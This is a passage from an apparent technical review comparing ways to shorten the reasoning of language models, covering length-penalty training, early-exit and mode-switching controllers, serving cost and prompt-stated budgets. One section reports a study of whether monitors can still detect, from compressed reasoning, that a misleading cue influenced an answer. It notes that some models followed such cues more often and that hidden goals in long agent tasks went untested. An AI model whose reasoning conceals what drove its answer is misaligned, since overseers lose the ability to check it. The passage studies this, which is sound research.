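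Ma and colleagues got better results by training in stages, using shorter solutions each time. On the school math problems of GSM8K, this cut QwQ-32B-Preview's responses from 741 tokens to 225, and accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.9%. Training on the shortest solutions from the start gave 92.2% accuracy.

Accuracy fell more on harder problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 14 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 before training, 6 after the basic version of the training and 11 after the staged version. QwQ-32B-Preview fell only from 14 to 13, but its AIME responses had a limit of 8,192 tokens, which probably held back the original model more than the compressed one.

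### Rewarding brevity

Reinforcement learning needs no short examples, because the model learns from its own responses. The other recipes differ mainly in how they reward those responses.

ThinkPrune uses a hard limit during training. A response earns 1 if it reaches the correct answer within L tokens and 0 otherwise. ThinkPrune trained on 2,470 competition problems in three rounds, with limits of 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens, and then tested with a limit of 32,768. L1-Max has the same kind of reward, but the caller can vary the limit.

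| Model | Accuracy on four math benchmarks | Mean tokens | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8 → 57.4 | 10,355 → 3,574 | 29.4 → 27.1 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 65.7 → 63.2 | 5,914 → 3,370 | 40.3 → 36.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.6 → 82.4 | 8,763 → 4,494 | 78.8 → 72.5 |

Only the first model kept its average accuracy. It had not been through reinforcement learning before, so the training probably made it better at mathematics as well as shortening its reasoning, while the other two models had less room to improve.

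Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 instead compares each response with the others to the same problem. As Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, write it, response i has the length score

λ_i = 0.5 − (n_i − n_min) / (n_max − n_min)

where n_i is its length, and n_min and n_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The reward is

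r_i = 1[correct] + β · λ_i for a correct response

r_i = β · min(0, λ_i) for a wrong one

and β sets the weight of length. If four responses have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, their length scores are 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5. If the shortest one is wrong, its score becomes 0, so a quick guess gains nothing from being quick. The formula uses only relative length, and four responses between 1,000 and 1,040 tokens could get the same scores. The pressure to be brief therefore continues after responses have become short, whereas ThinkPrune's limit has no effect on responses that already fit.

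O1-Pruner compares each response with a reference, which is the model as it was before training:

R = L_ref / L − 1 + λ · (A − A_ref)

L is the length of the response, and A is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. L_ref and A_ref are the reference model's average length and accuracy on the same problem. A correct answer earns more on a problem the reference model usually gets wrong, so accuracy matters most on hard problems. But if the reference model never solves a problem, A_ref is 0, and even a wrong response earns a positive reward if it is shorter than average. On three sets of math problems that QwQ-32B-Preview could mostly solve, the method cut the mean length from 1,717 tokens to 1,121 and raised accuracy from 88.2% to 89.3%.

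### Learning when not to think

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, train a model to choose between a short answer and long reasoning. The first token of the response announces the choice. A correct short answer earns 1, a correct long one earns 1 − γ, and a wrong answer of either kind earns −1. If p_short and p_long are the chances of success in the two modes, long reasoning has the higher expected reward when

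p_short < (1 − γ/2) · p_long

If γ is 0.2 and long mode has a 90% chance of success, the model should use long mode only when a short answer would have less than an 81% chance of being right.

The usual training objective averages over all tokens in a response, so the first token, which selects the mode, has little weight, especially in long responses. The model can then settle on a single mode early in training. Fang and colleagues avoid this by giving the first token a fixed weight, regardless of response length.

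Their 1.5-billion-parameter model chose long reasoning on 13% of GSM8K problems, 52% of MATH-500 problems and all AIME 2024 problems. On MATH-500, it used less than half the tokens, but accuracy fell from 86.1% to 81.8%. On AIME, it used 61% fewer tokens and accuracy hardly changed. The model never skipped long reasoning on AIME, so the training must also have shortened the long reasoning itself.

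### Would more examples help?

The losses on hard problems might come from too little training data. Lu and colleagues tested this by training the concise adapter for Qwen3-8B on three datasets, with one pass through each. The table shows accuracy in percent, with mean tokens in brackets.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.67 (11,975) | 92.30 (5,104) | 95.45 (2,403) |
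| 7,000 | 26.66 (7,412) | 80.60 (1,751) | 82.52 (217) |
| 40,000 | 30.00 (6,021) | 82.40 (1,535) | 92.89 (534) |
| 300,000 | 27.99 (5,734) | 83.24 (1,662) | 93.50 (537) |

On AIME, the three adapters differ by about one problem in 30, and all of them lose more than half of the original accuracy, so more data of this kind doesn't fix the loss. The source of the solutions may matter more than their number. The 7,000 examples are GSM8K's own brief solutions to school problems, and the other two sets contain answers from Qwen3-14B with thinking turned off. A model that answers without thinking can't correctly solve most problems that need long reasoning, so the training data contains few examples of how to solve them.

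Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limitation, because the model learns from its own attempts and can still earn a reward for a long solution that fits within the limit. Results for QwQ-32B suggest the difference is large. At full strength, Lu and colleagues' adapter shortened the model's AIME responses by 40%, and accuracy fell from 65.5% to 28.7%. ThinkPrune shortened them by 45%, and accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 72.5%. The tests used different token limits, which may explain why the starting accuracies differ but is unlikely to explain why one method lost 37 points and the other 6. The adapter experiment is therefore good evidence against imitating answers written without thinking, but weak evidence against compression in general.

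### What a training limit does to larger budgets

Reinforcement learning has its own problem, which testing at a single token limit can fail to reveal. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on math problems with limits of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens per response. They scored unfinished responses as wrong, as is common, then tested each model at limits far above its training limit. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's combined accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025.

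| Training | 4k limit | 8k limit | 16k limit | 32k limit | 64k limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.3 | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 8k limit | 22.7 | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 8.9 | 32.4 | 57.5 | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| Same, but unfinished responses have to give an answer | 0.1 | 7.0 | 31.6 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
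| Imitating its own solutions that ended within 4k | 0.3 | 7.8 | 30.3 | 63.5 | 83.0 |
| Imitating its own solutions that software cut off at 4k | 7.1 | 18.5 | 26.1 | 37.7 | 40.4 |

The trained model is far more accurate than the original at 8,000 tokens but far less accurate at 64,000. Its accuracy stops rising at 16,000 tokens, while the original's keeps improving. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization. The same reversal appeared in all 18 of their main runs, which covered three models, two limits for each model and three random seeds.

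Part of the gain from training at low token limits comes from finishing the response in time. The original model almost never completed an AIME response within 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 9.4% when software inserted the end-of-thinking marker and requested an answer. A model trained with a 4,000-token limit still did about 25 points better, so on AIME the training also taught faster reasoning. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, inserting the marker raised the original model's accuracy from 4% to 60% without any training.

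The later loss probably occurs because unfinished responses receive no reward. With an 8,000-token limit, the original model failed to finish 79% of the training problems, so the training discouraged long reasoning whether or not it was going well. Requesting an answer from those unfinished responses removed most of the loss, but also the whole gain at 8,000 tokens. The two supervised runs fit this explanation. Training on solutions that had ended naturally caused no loss but didn't help at low limits, while training on solutions that had been cut off caused the largest loss in the table. None of the variants kept both the full gain and the original model's accuracy at 64,000 tokens.

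These results also weaken an argument in *ThinkPrune*. Hou and colleagues noticed that their trained models often exceeded the training limit on AIME, and concluded that deep thinking had survived. But the Qwen model trained with a 4,000-token limit also exceeded it, averaging about 5,000 tokens, and still scored 30 points below the original at 64,000. Adding "Wait" up to four times to make it continue used about 2,600 more tokens and didn't raise its AIME accuracy.

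On other tasks, training shortened outputs considerably with little loss of accuracy. With the 8,000-token training limit, mean output on LiveCodeBench fell from 38,300 tokens to 8,300, and accuracy at 64,000 tokens fell by one point. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by 2.2 points and token use by more than half. All three models are small, so the size of the effect in frontier models is an open question.

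### Penalizing some tokens more than others

Ordinary length penalties apply equally to useful checks and pointless repetition. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) varies the penalty according to the purpose of the text. During training, a small classifier labels each chunk as reasoning, execution or revision, and a chunk can have several labels. The penalty is 10% lower for chunks of pure reasoning and 10% higher for chunks that repeat an earlier sentence exactly. The classifier is not used at decoding time.

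Compared with an existing token-level penalty, this shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 3.13%, from 7,188 tokens to 6,963, with the same pass@1 of 62.07%. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 86.08% to 87.67%. Penalizing repetition alone produced almost none of this improvement, so the labels seem to help. But the improvement is small, and the classifier is poor at recognizing revision, text in which a model catches its mistakes. On held-out math chunks, it identified only 27 of the 62 that contained revision.

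### Can people still check the reasoning?

People and monitoring software read the chain of thought to find out why a model gave an answer, and compression could remove the sentences they need. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They trained each model separately with ThinkPrune, the group-relative penalty and L1, and ran the L1 models at three budgets, for 15 settings in all.

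They measured faithfulness by how well the reasoning helps other models predict what the model will do in a similar case, such as a patient who differs only in genetic risk. If a_no is the accuracy of these predictions without the chain of thought and a_cot the accuracy with it, the score is

NSG = (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

For the original Olmo3-7B, reading the reasoning raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%. This was a gain of 13.7 points out of a possible 35.8, or an NSG of 38.4%. After L1 training, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, NSG fell to 21.3%.

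Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, and the main reason was usually that the trained models had become less consistent, rather than that explanations were missing. An explanation can't be used to predict an answer that changes from one run to the next. When predicting diabetes, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. After the same L1 training, it still named glucose as the main factor, but it answered yes in 91% of samples for the diabetic group and in about a quarter of samples for patients with normal glucose. Across the settings, the change in NSG correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46). The group-relative penalty even raised Qwen3-8B's NSG from 29.8% to 33.1% while shortening its reasoning by 65%.

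To measure monitorability, a narrower property, the researchers added a misleading cue to the prompt, such as the user's political views or a claim that most colleagues favor a certain diagnosis. A monitor had to tell from the reasoning alone whether the cue had influenced the answer. The score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of influenced answers the monitor catches with the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly passes.

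When the cue was the user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. Admitting such an influence takes only a sentence. Heavy compression made the medical cues harder to detect. Most models lost 0.1 or less, but all three lost more than 0.2 with L1's smallest budget of 512 tokens, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some trained models also followed the medical cues more often, so a monitor has more influenced answers to catch.

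The results are reassuring about moderate compression in small models answering single questions. They don't cover agents that might hide a goal over a long task, because models this small can't complete the tasks that test for this behavior.

### What the caller loses

A model with a fixed reasoning length reasons for as long on a curious reader's question as on a pharmacist's. The caller can shorten the reasoning with a token cap but can't lengthen it. On AIME, a caller willing to pay for 64,000 tokens would do much better with the original model. If the shortening was trained into an adapter and the provider keeps it separate from the model's weights, setting the adapter's strength to zero restores the original model.

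Training a model at several effort levels also keeps long reasoning available, because long solutions still earn rewards at the higher settings. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that this may prevent budget internalization. One of their experiments shows that training with a single budget isn't enough. They stated a 4,000-token budget in every training prompt, then left it out at test time. The model scored 52.2% on AIME, compared with 76.1% for the original, so it had not learned to apply the limit only when the prompt stated it. ORBIT trained its modes at several limits, and its highest mode slightly exceeded the original model's average accuracy.

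Effort levels recover only part of what the caller loses. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests, raising L1's budget to 3,000 tokens didn't restore the faithfulness of Olmo3-7B, whose NSG stayed 18 points below the original. Even the highest effort level is limited by its training. ORBIT's was trained with at most 32,000 tokens per response, and using more than that may not improve accuracy further.

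## Do adaptive controllers beat compression at the same cost?

If a few hard steps determine whether an answer is right, a controller that allows detailed reasoning only at those steps should produce more correct answers than a compressed model using the same number of tokens. MixReasoning allows a fairly direct test because it switches an adapter that makes the model's reasoning concise on and off during the response. Leaving the adapter on throughout provides the compressed model for comparison.

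Lu and colleagues tested four open models (DeepSeek-R1-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B) on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. They averaged five runs and limited every response to 16,384 tokens. Averaged across benchmarks, MixReasoning used 23% to 28% fewer tokens than full reasoning, depending on the model. The reduction on individual benchmarks ranged from 13% to 49%. With the adapter always on, accuracy on AIME fell sharply, for example from 64.7% to 30.0% for Qwen3-8B.

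The collapse is not yet a comparison at the same cost, because the always-concise model also used fewer tokens than MixReasoning. One way to match the cost is to imagine a service that tosses a weighted coin for each question and answers it either entirely in detailed mode or entirely in concise mode. On AIME, the service would match MixReasoning's 8,873 tokens if it chose detailed mode with probability

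(8,873 − 6,021) / (11,975 − 6,021) = 0.48

and its expected accuracy would be 30.0 + 0.48 × 34.7 = 46.6%. The table repeats this calculation for the seven benchmarks on which Lu and colleagues give figures for both modes of Qwen3-8B. Accuracy is in percent, with mean tokens in brackets, and the coin toss uses as many tokens as MixReasoning.

| Benchmark | Always detailed | Always concise | Coin toss | MixReasoning |
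|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 64.7 (11,975) | 30.0 (6,021) | 46.6 | 67.3 (8,873) |
| MATH-500 | 92.3 (5,104) | 82.4 (1,535) | 87.8 | 92.8 (3,483) |
| GSM8K | 95.5 (2,403) | 92.9 (534) | 94.1 | 95.9 (1,389) |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4 (1,183) | 74.9 (703) | 78.3 | 83.9 (895) |
| StrategyQA | 77.3 (1,304) | 75.0 (989) | 76.4 | 77.0 (1,184) |
| HumanEval | 92.0 (2,881) | 90.9 (2,543) | 91.2 | 93.3 (2,643) |
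| LiveCodeBench | 44.3 (8,352) | 46.2 (7,289) | 45.5 | 45.0 (7,689) |

MixReasoning beats the coin toss by 21 points on AIME and by five or six on MATH-500 and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Its lead is about two points or less on GSM8K, HumanEval and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps). On LiveCodeBench, the always-concise model is more accurate than MixReasoning and uses fewer tokens. The savings over full reasoning are also smaller outside mathematics, at 8% on both coding benchmarks and 9% on StrategyQA.

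The controller helps most where the concise adapter does worst, and this adapter is a weak example of compression. With QwQ-32B on AIME, the adapter lost far more accuracy than ThinkPrune did for a similar reduction in length. The controller's advantage over the adapter therefore supports mixing the two modes within a response, but it doesn't show that a controller would beat the best trained compression.

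### The frontier with other methods

The first version of the MixReasoning paper compares the method with five others on Qwen3-8B. These include NoWait, which stops the model from writing words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", and ConciseHint, which inserts reminders to be brief while the model reasons.

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 63.33 (12,205) | 93.20 (5,192) | 95.83 (2,239) |
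| Prompt asking for brevity | 58.97 (11,481) | 92.05 (4,391) | 93.82 (1,619) |
| CoT-Valve | 59.67 (11,281) | 92.75 (4,591) | 94.82 (1,622) |
| ConciseHint | 64.17 (11,228) | 91.98 (3,143) | 95.53 (1,593) |
| NoWait | 61.81 (10,786) | 92.40 (3,232) | 95.38 (1,406) |
| DEER | 61.00 (9,017) | 92.60 (3,032) | 95.20 (1,071) |
| MixReasoning | 64.33 (10,738) | 93.13 (3,531) | 95.62 (1,217) |

On AIME, MixReasoning is more accurate and uses fewer tokens than every other method except DEER. DEER is 3.3 points less accurate than MixReasoning but uses 16% fewer tokens, so both are on the frontier. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the frontier consists of DEER, MixReasoning and full reasoning. DEER is about half a point less accurate than MixReasoning on these two benchmarks and uses 12% to 14% fewer tokens. At $10 per million output tokens, MixReasoning's extra 499 tokens per problem on MATH-500 are worth paying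 for only if the half-point gap is real and a correct answer is worth more than about 94 cents.

The results are similar in the later version of the paper, which uses a new adapter and switching rule. MixReasoning still beats several rivals on both accuracy and token use on AIME, while DEER still uses fewer tokens and is slightly less accurate on MATH-500 and GSM8K. The same is true of NoWait on GPQA-Diamond, which the first version didn't include.

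The ranking can also change with the model. In the first version's results for Qwen3-14B on AIME, DEER scored 68.34% with 7,894 tokens and NoWait scored 68.81% with 8,786. Both were more accurate than MixReasoning and used fewer tokens, as MixReasoning scored 67.89% with 9,431. NoWait has no controller and bans the same words at every step, which makes it closer to compression than to adaptive control.

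Across the first version's three models and three benchmarks, MixReasoning beats CoT-Valve, the trained compressor in the table, on both accuracy and token use in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, CoT-Valve uses fewer tokens but is less accurate. Taken at face value, these results clearly favor the controller over compression.

### Were the rivals at their best?

CoT-Valve is adjustable, but its row shows only one setting. Fang and colleagues ran it at three adapter strengths on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the results depended heavily on the strength. Accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 70.6% with 3,723 tokens to 80.4% with 5,820. Even the best score was below the original model's 86.1%, which took 5,675 tokens, so CoT-Valve may be an easy method to beat.

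The first version of the MixReasoning paper varies the settings of CoT-Valve and of the brevity prompt, but only on GSM8K, the easiest of its benchmarks. MixReasoning did better than both across the range. DEER and NoWait have no comparable results across settings. Lu and colleagues studied several thresholds for their own controller on MATH-500, one of the test sets. A rival with one published setting is less likely to reach the frontier than a method whose developers explored its settings.

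The later version also compares MixReasoning with Thinkless, but the two were tested on models of different sizes and with different token limits. The Thinkless figures for AIME (27.33% with 7,099 tokens), MATH-500 (81.84% with 2,555) and GSM8K (84.18% with 624) are exactly those that Fang and colleagues published for their 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the smallest model that Lu and colleagues tested has about seven billion parameters. Thinkless's starting model scored only 28.00% on AIME, so the low AIME score mostly reflects the size of the model. That starting model also averaged 18,063 tokens on AIME, which is impossible under a limit of 16,384.

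DEER's results on MATH-500 vary widely between papers, as they do on AIME 2025. With Qwen3-8B, Nagle and colleagues report 79.9% accuracy for DEER with 2,602 tokens, while Lu and colleagues report 92.6% with 3,032. The two teams' scores for full reasoning differ by only about two points. Nagle and colleagues' own exit predictor, TERMINATOR, is more accurate than DEER in their table and uses fewer tokens, with 90.7% accuracy and 2,425 tokens. It would still use fewer tokens than DEER in Lu and colleagues' results, but would be less accurate.

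TERMINATOR also looks competitive with MixReasoning on easier problems. On MATH-500, it cut Qwen3-8B's tokens by 52% and lost 0.4 points, while MixReasoning cut them by 32% and gained 0.5. On AIME, both methods saved about a quarter of the tokens, but TERMINATOR lost five points and MixReasoning gained almost three. This favors MixReasoning, though the teams used different years of the competition.

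The 16,384-token limit complicates the comparison with full reasoning. As in SABER's tests, a method that shortens the reasoning gets credit for finishing within the limit, but its token saving looks smaller than it would without the limit.

### Four correct answers in 150

In the later version, MixReasoning scored 67.33% on AIME and full reasoning scored 64.67%, which is 101 and 97 correct answers out of 150 (30 problems, each run five times). Treating all 150 attempts as independent gives the 2.7-point gap a standard error of about 5.5 points, but this misstates the noise because the five runs use the same problems and a model tends to solve the same ones every time.

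A better estimate needs the number of successful runs for each problem. Lu and colleagues don't list these, but they do report the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for k from 2 to 5, and the counts follow from those figures. For full reasoning the chance at k = 5 is 73.33%, so the model solved 22 of the 30 problems at least once and never solved the other eight. At k = 4 the chance is 72.67%, which is only possible if it solved exactly one problem in a single run. Continuing in this way gives the number of problems in each group:

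| Successful runs out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 12 |
| MixReasoning | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 16 |

If p_i is the share of successful runs on problem i, the squared standard error of the average over these 30 problems is

SE² = (1/30²) · Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / 4

where the 4 is the number of runs minus one. This gives about 2.1 points for each method and 2.9 points for the gap between them. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −3 to +8 points. For a new set of 30 problems the uncertainty would be larger, because MixReasoning may help on some problems and hurt on others.

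The data therefore support the claim that MixReasoning saves about a quarter of the tokens on AIME at similar accuracy to full reasoning. They make a loss of more than three points on these problems unlikely, but they don't show that MixReasoning is more accurate. Its 21-point lead over the coin toss is much too large to be noise from repeated runs.

Most other gaps on the frontier are too small to trust. DEER's 3.3-point deficit on AIME is not much larger than the standard error above. On MATH-500, the half-point gap between DEER and MixReasoning is fewer than three questions out of 500. Full reasoning with the same model scored 93.2% on that benchmark in the first version of the paper and 92.3% in the later one, so repeating the experiment changed the score by more than the gap between the two methods.

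### From tokens to time and money

The simplest measurements suggest that generating fewer tokens also saves time, as it did for MixReasoning and TERMINATOR. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) ran early exit with Qwen3-8B in vLLM, a widely used serving program, and also found that mean response time fell in proportion to the tokens generated.

Running time may not be proportional to token count when a method interrupts the model often. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that trial answers made DEER slower than full reasoning. Trial answers add tokens, and each interruption may also make the request wait in the server's queue.

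Interrupting the model for trial answers can also add computation. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens about a question on two people's ages, though it would have answered correctly if interrupted from token 512 on. Suppose a controller requests trial answers after 0, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 tokens and stops at the last of these. It generates 796 tokens including the trial answers, 25% fewer than full reasoning. If the serving software can reuse its cache, the interruptions add no further computation.

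If it can't, the controller has to send the reasoning so far as input for every trial answer, and again each time the model resumes. This adds 3,328 input tokens. If an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token, the total equals the cost of 1,462 output tokens, 37% more than letting the model finish. A fixed cutoff at 512 tokens interrupts only once and would cost the equivalent of about 620 output tokens. The same controller decisions can therefore cost more or less than letting the model finish, depending on the serving software.

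Batching, in which a server generates tokens for several users in the same step, can lower the provider's cost per token while making each user wait longer. *Exstill* (2026) measured a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on an NVIDIA B300 chip. Going from one user to sixteen raised total output from 445 to 2,346 tokens per second, but each user's share fell to about 147. A 10,000-token response would then take 68 seconds instead of 22. Even if it were cut to half that length, it would take 34 seconds, longer than the full response takes with one user.

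Memory limits how many requests a server can batch, and controllers differ in how much they need. TERMINATOR halved the median peak size of the KV cache on MATH-500 and reduced it by 22% on GPQA. MixReasoning's second cache works against such savings. Because the cache grows with every token, the memory a response occupies, added up over its running time, is roughly proportional to the square of its length. On AIME, MixReasoning's responses were 74% as long as full reasoning, so two complete caches would occupy

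2 × 0.74² ≈ 1.10

times as much memory over the whole response. In that worst case, a busy server would save 26% of the decoding steps but need about 10% more memory. On GSM8K, where the responses were 58% as long, the same calculation gives 0.67. A compressed model needs only one cache, so at equal length it has an advantage that token counts don't include.

### Independent comparisons

Researchers have reasons to present their own methods well, so tests by others deserve more weight. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) compared ten early-exit methods on five models and eight benchmarks, which included coding and factual questions. For each question, the researchers generated one full chain of thought of up to 32,768 tokens and replayed it to every method, so the methods differed only in where they stopped. The table gives accuracy in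 percent for two of the models.

| | gpt-oss-20b: math and science | gpt-oss-20b: coding | gpt-oss-20b: factual | Qwen3.5-9B: math and science | Qwen3.5-9B: coding | Qwen3.5-9B: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 82.4 | 51.0 | 61.1 | 82.1 | 53.0 | 63.5 |
| No reasoning | 38.1 | 38.5 | 53.6 | 51.3 | 35.6 | 58.7 |
| Statistical Early Exit | 82.4 | 51.4 | 60.9 | 84.1 | 53.5 | 63.5 |
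| DEER | 77.3 | 52.8 | 59.4 | 74.0 | 44.5 | 58.1 |
| CoDE-Stop | 60.1 | 42.4 | 59.3 | 59.0 | 36.4 | 57.3 |

Statistical Early Exit, which uses statistics of the model's uncertainty to decide when to stop, preserved accuracy but saved few tokens. Methods that saved more tokens usually lost more accuracy, and no method was consistently best. The losses were much larger than in the developers' papers. CoDE-Stop lost more than 20 points on mathematics and science with both models in the table, compared with at most about five points on average in its original tests. Settings that suit older models apparently don't transfer to newer ones.

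On the factual questions, early exit was sometimes worse than no reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B scored 56.9% with full reasoning, 52.4% with none and 46.5% with DEER. But R1-Qwen3-8B scored 56.5% with DEER, slightly above the 54.0% it scored with full reasoning.

Coding is difficult because a program usually opens with imports and function headers, so a model can be very confident about the first 20 tokens of a trial answer even though they contain none of the solution. Nguyen and colleagues allowed 100 tokens for trial answers in coding, but the tradeoff was still poor for most models. They left methods that need complete trial answers out of the main coding comparison because every check would require writing a whole program.

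Their efficiency ranking needs some care to interpret. Their measure, TITE, compares the tokens each method needs with the tokens needed by a best case chosen with hindsight, at a series of accuracy targets between no reasoning and that best case. Solving easy questions with few tokens raises the score a lot. On mathematics and science with Gemma 4 E4B, a combination of methods scored highest (0.406) with 45.8% accuracy, although full reasoning reached 60.4%. TERMINATOR's very low accuracies, such as 28.6% on R1-Qwen3-8B, are weak evidence against the original method, because Nguyen and colleagues retrained it on mathematics alone and with different labels.

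The audit covers only methods that leave the reasoning text unchanged up to the stopping point, which excludes MixReasoning, NoWait and trained compression. It therefore weakens the case for early exit but doesn't support compression.

Dong and colleagues come closer to an equal comparison of adaptive and uniform control. They tested a learned stopping rule against a static budget, which cuts off reasoning after the same number of tokens on every question. Both had to meet the same limit on how many questions the model could answer correctly with full reasoning but not with shortened reasoning. Across 15 pairings of a Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1 model with a task, the learned rule saved an average of 22.7% of the tokens and the static budget saved 20.5%.

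The average difference is small, but some individual differences are large. With at most 5% of questions lost, the static budget saved 33.6% of Qwen3-32B's tokens on GSM8K, and the learned rule saved 17.0 percentage points more. On MMLU-Pro, the learned rule saved 14.3 points less than the static budget. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the better choice changed at least once as the permitted loss rose from 5% to 20%. Rules calibrated on one benchmark and used on another exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairs.

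Like trained compression, a static budget is a uniform control, but it is about the crudest one. An adaptive rule that beats a static budget by only two points on average may therefore not beat a well-trained compressed model. Dong and colleagues recommend calibrating both kinds of control on questions from the actual workload and using whichever meets the limit with less compute.

### An experiment that would settle it

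A decisive test would build both kinds of method on the same recent open model. The compressed versions would include models trained by reinforcement learning at several length limits and the concise adapter at several fixed strengths. The adaptive versions would include mode switching and early exit, each at several thresholds. Each method would get the same amount of tuning on separate questions, so that the test compares whole curves instead of single favorable points. Comparisons with the original model under a range of enforced budgets, and with random switching between modes, would show how much any method gains from its decisions.

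The questions should cover mathematics, science, coding and factual knowledge, with a token limit high enough that full reasoning almost always finishes. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points requires a standard error of about 0.7 points. Going by the AIME counts above, that takes at least 500 problems of similar difficulty with five runs per problem, compared with the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

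Comparisons should count deleted text, trial answers and repeated prefills. They should also include response times on both an idle server and a full one, with the slowest responses reported separately. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) recommends reporting the median, 95th and 99th percentiles of response time, because the same token budget can take more or less time depending on batching and cache reuse.

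The most important comparison is between the mode-switching controller and the model compressed by reinforcement learning, at the same measured cost on hard problems. If the compressed model does as well, the controller isn't worth its extra memory and tuning. If the controller does better, the next test is to run it on the compressed model, since it may save little on a model that already reasons briefly.

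## Does the requested setting control how long a model reasons?

A comparison at equal cost helps callers only if they can get the amount of reasoning they request. A caller who requests 2,000 thinking tokens and gets 4,000 pays twice what they expected for thinking. Adherence, or how closely the actual length matches the requested length, is poor when the number is written into a prompt. Software can enforce a limit exactly, but the answer may get worse. Trained effort levels don't specify a length, so adherence can only mean that a higher level lengthens the reasoning by a predictable amount.

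### Budgets stated in the prompt

Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B that it had at most 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 thinking tokens. The prompt also asked for a strategy suited to the budget, but nothing enforced the limit. The model answered the GPQA-Diamond questions three times at each budget and three times with no budget in the prompt. The last column shows how many of the runs without a stated budget would have fitted within each limit.

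| Stated budget | Median thinking tokens | Runs within budget | Ordinary runs within the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3,740.5 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 2,048 | 3,647 | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| 8,192 | 3,698.5 | 90.6% | 83.7% |
| 16,384 | 3,925 | 99.2% | 99.2% |

A 32-fold increase in the budget raised the median reasoning length by only 5%. The high compliance at 16,384 tokens isn't evidence that the model followed the budget, because just as many runs without the prompt fit within that length. The prompt did have some effect, since the median without it was 4,486.5 tokens. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, it shortened typical reasoning by 12% to 17%, regardless of the budget it stated.

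The relationship between the length L and the budget B can be summarized by a slope s:

log L = constant + s · log B

The slope s would be 1 if reasoning length rose in proportion to the budget and 0 if the budget had no effect. The budget is a maximum, so a slope below 1 is fine when the budget is generous but a failure when most runs exceed it. The measured slopes were 0.012 on GPQA and 0.018 on MMLU-Pro. At 0.012, doubling the budget makes the reasoning less than 1% longer.

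A second experiment tested the effect of the number separately from the effect of the words around it. Qwen3-14B answered each of 500 MMLU-Pro questions eight times under each of nine conditions, seven of which appear here.

| Instruction | Median thinking tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 1,083 |
| An irrelevant number, 512 | 1,020 |
| At most 512 tokens, with no other advice | 924 |
| At most 2,048 tokens, with advice on strategy | 921 |
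| At most 512 tokens, with advice on strategy | 900 |
| A limited budget, with no number | 874 |
| Reason very concisely and answer early | 679 |

The model reasoned slightly less when the prompt mentioned a limited budget without a number than when it specified 512 tokens. The budget seems to have worked as a general hint to be brief.

Carlon and colleagues found a matching pattern in the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer. They trained a simple classifier to infer from these vectures which of four budgets the prompt contained. Just before the reasoning began, the classifier was right about 94% of the time on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. After 64 thinking tokens its accuracy had fallen to 26%, and it mostly stayed near chance after that. A similar classifier could still detect whether the prompt had contained a budget at all, with 62% to 70% accuracy against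 a chance level of 50%. These results don't prove that the model had lost the number, which remained in the prompt, where attention could retrieve it. A simple classifier can also miss information stored in a more complex form. But the model showed little sign of tracking its remaining budget.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports that models kept somewhat closer to the requested length on GSM8K's school math problems. When asked for 256, 512 and 1,024 thinking tokens, Qwen3-8B used 433, 667 and 735 on average, and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B used 397, 479 and 565. Verma concludes that the problem determines the length and that the request is only advisory.

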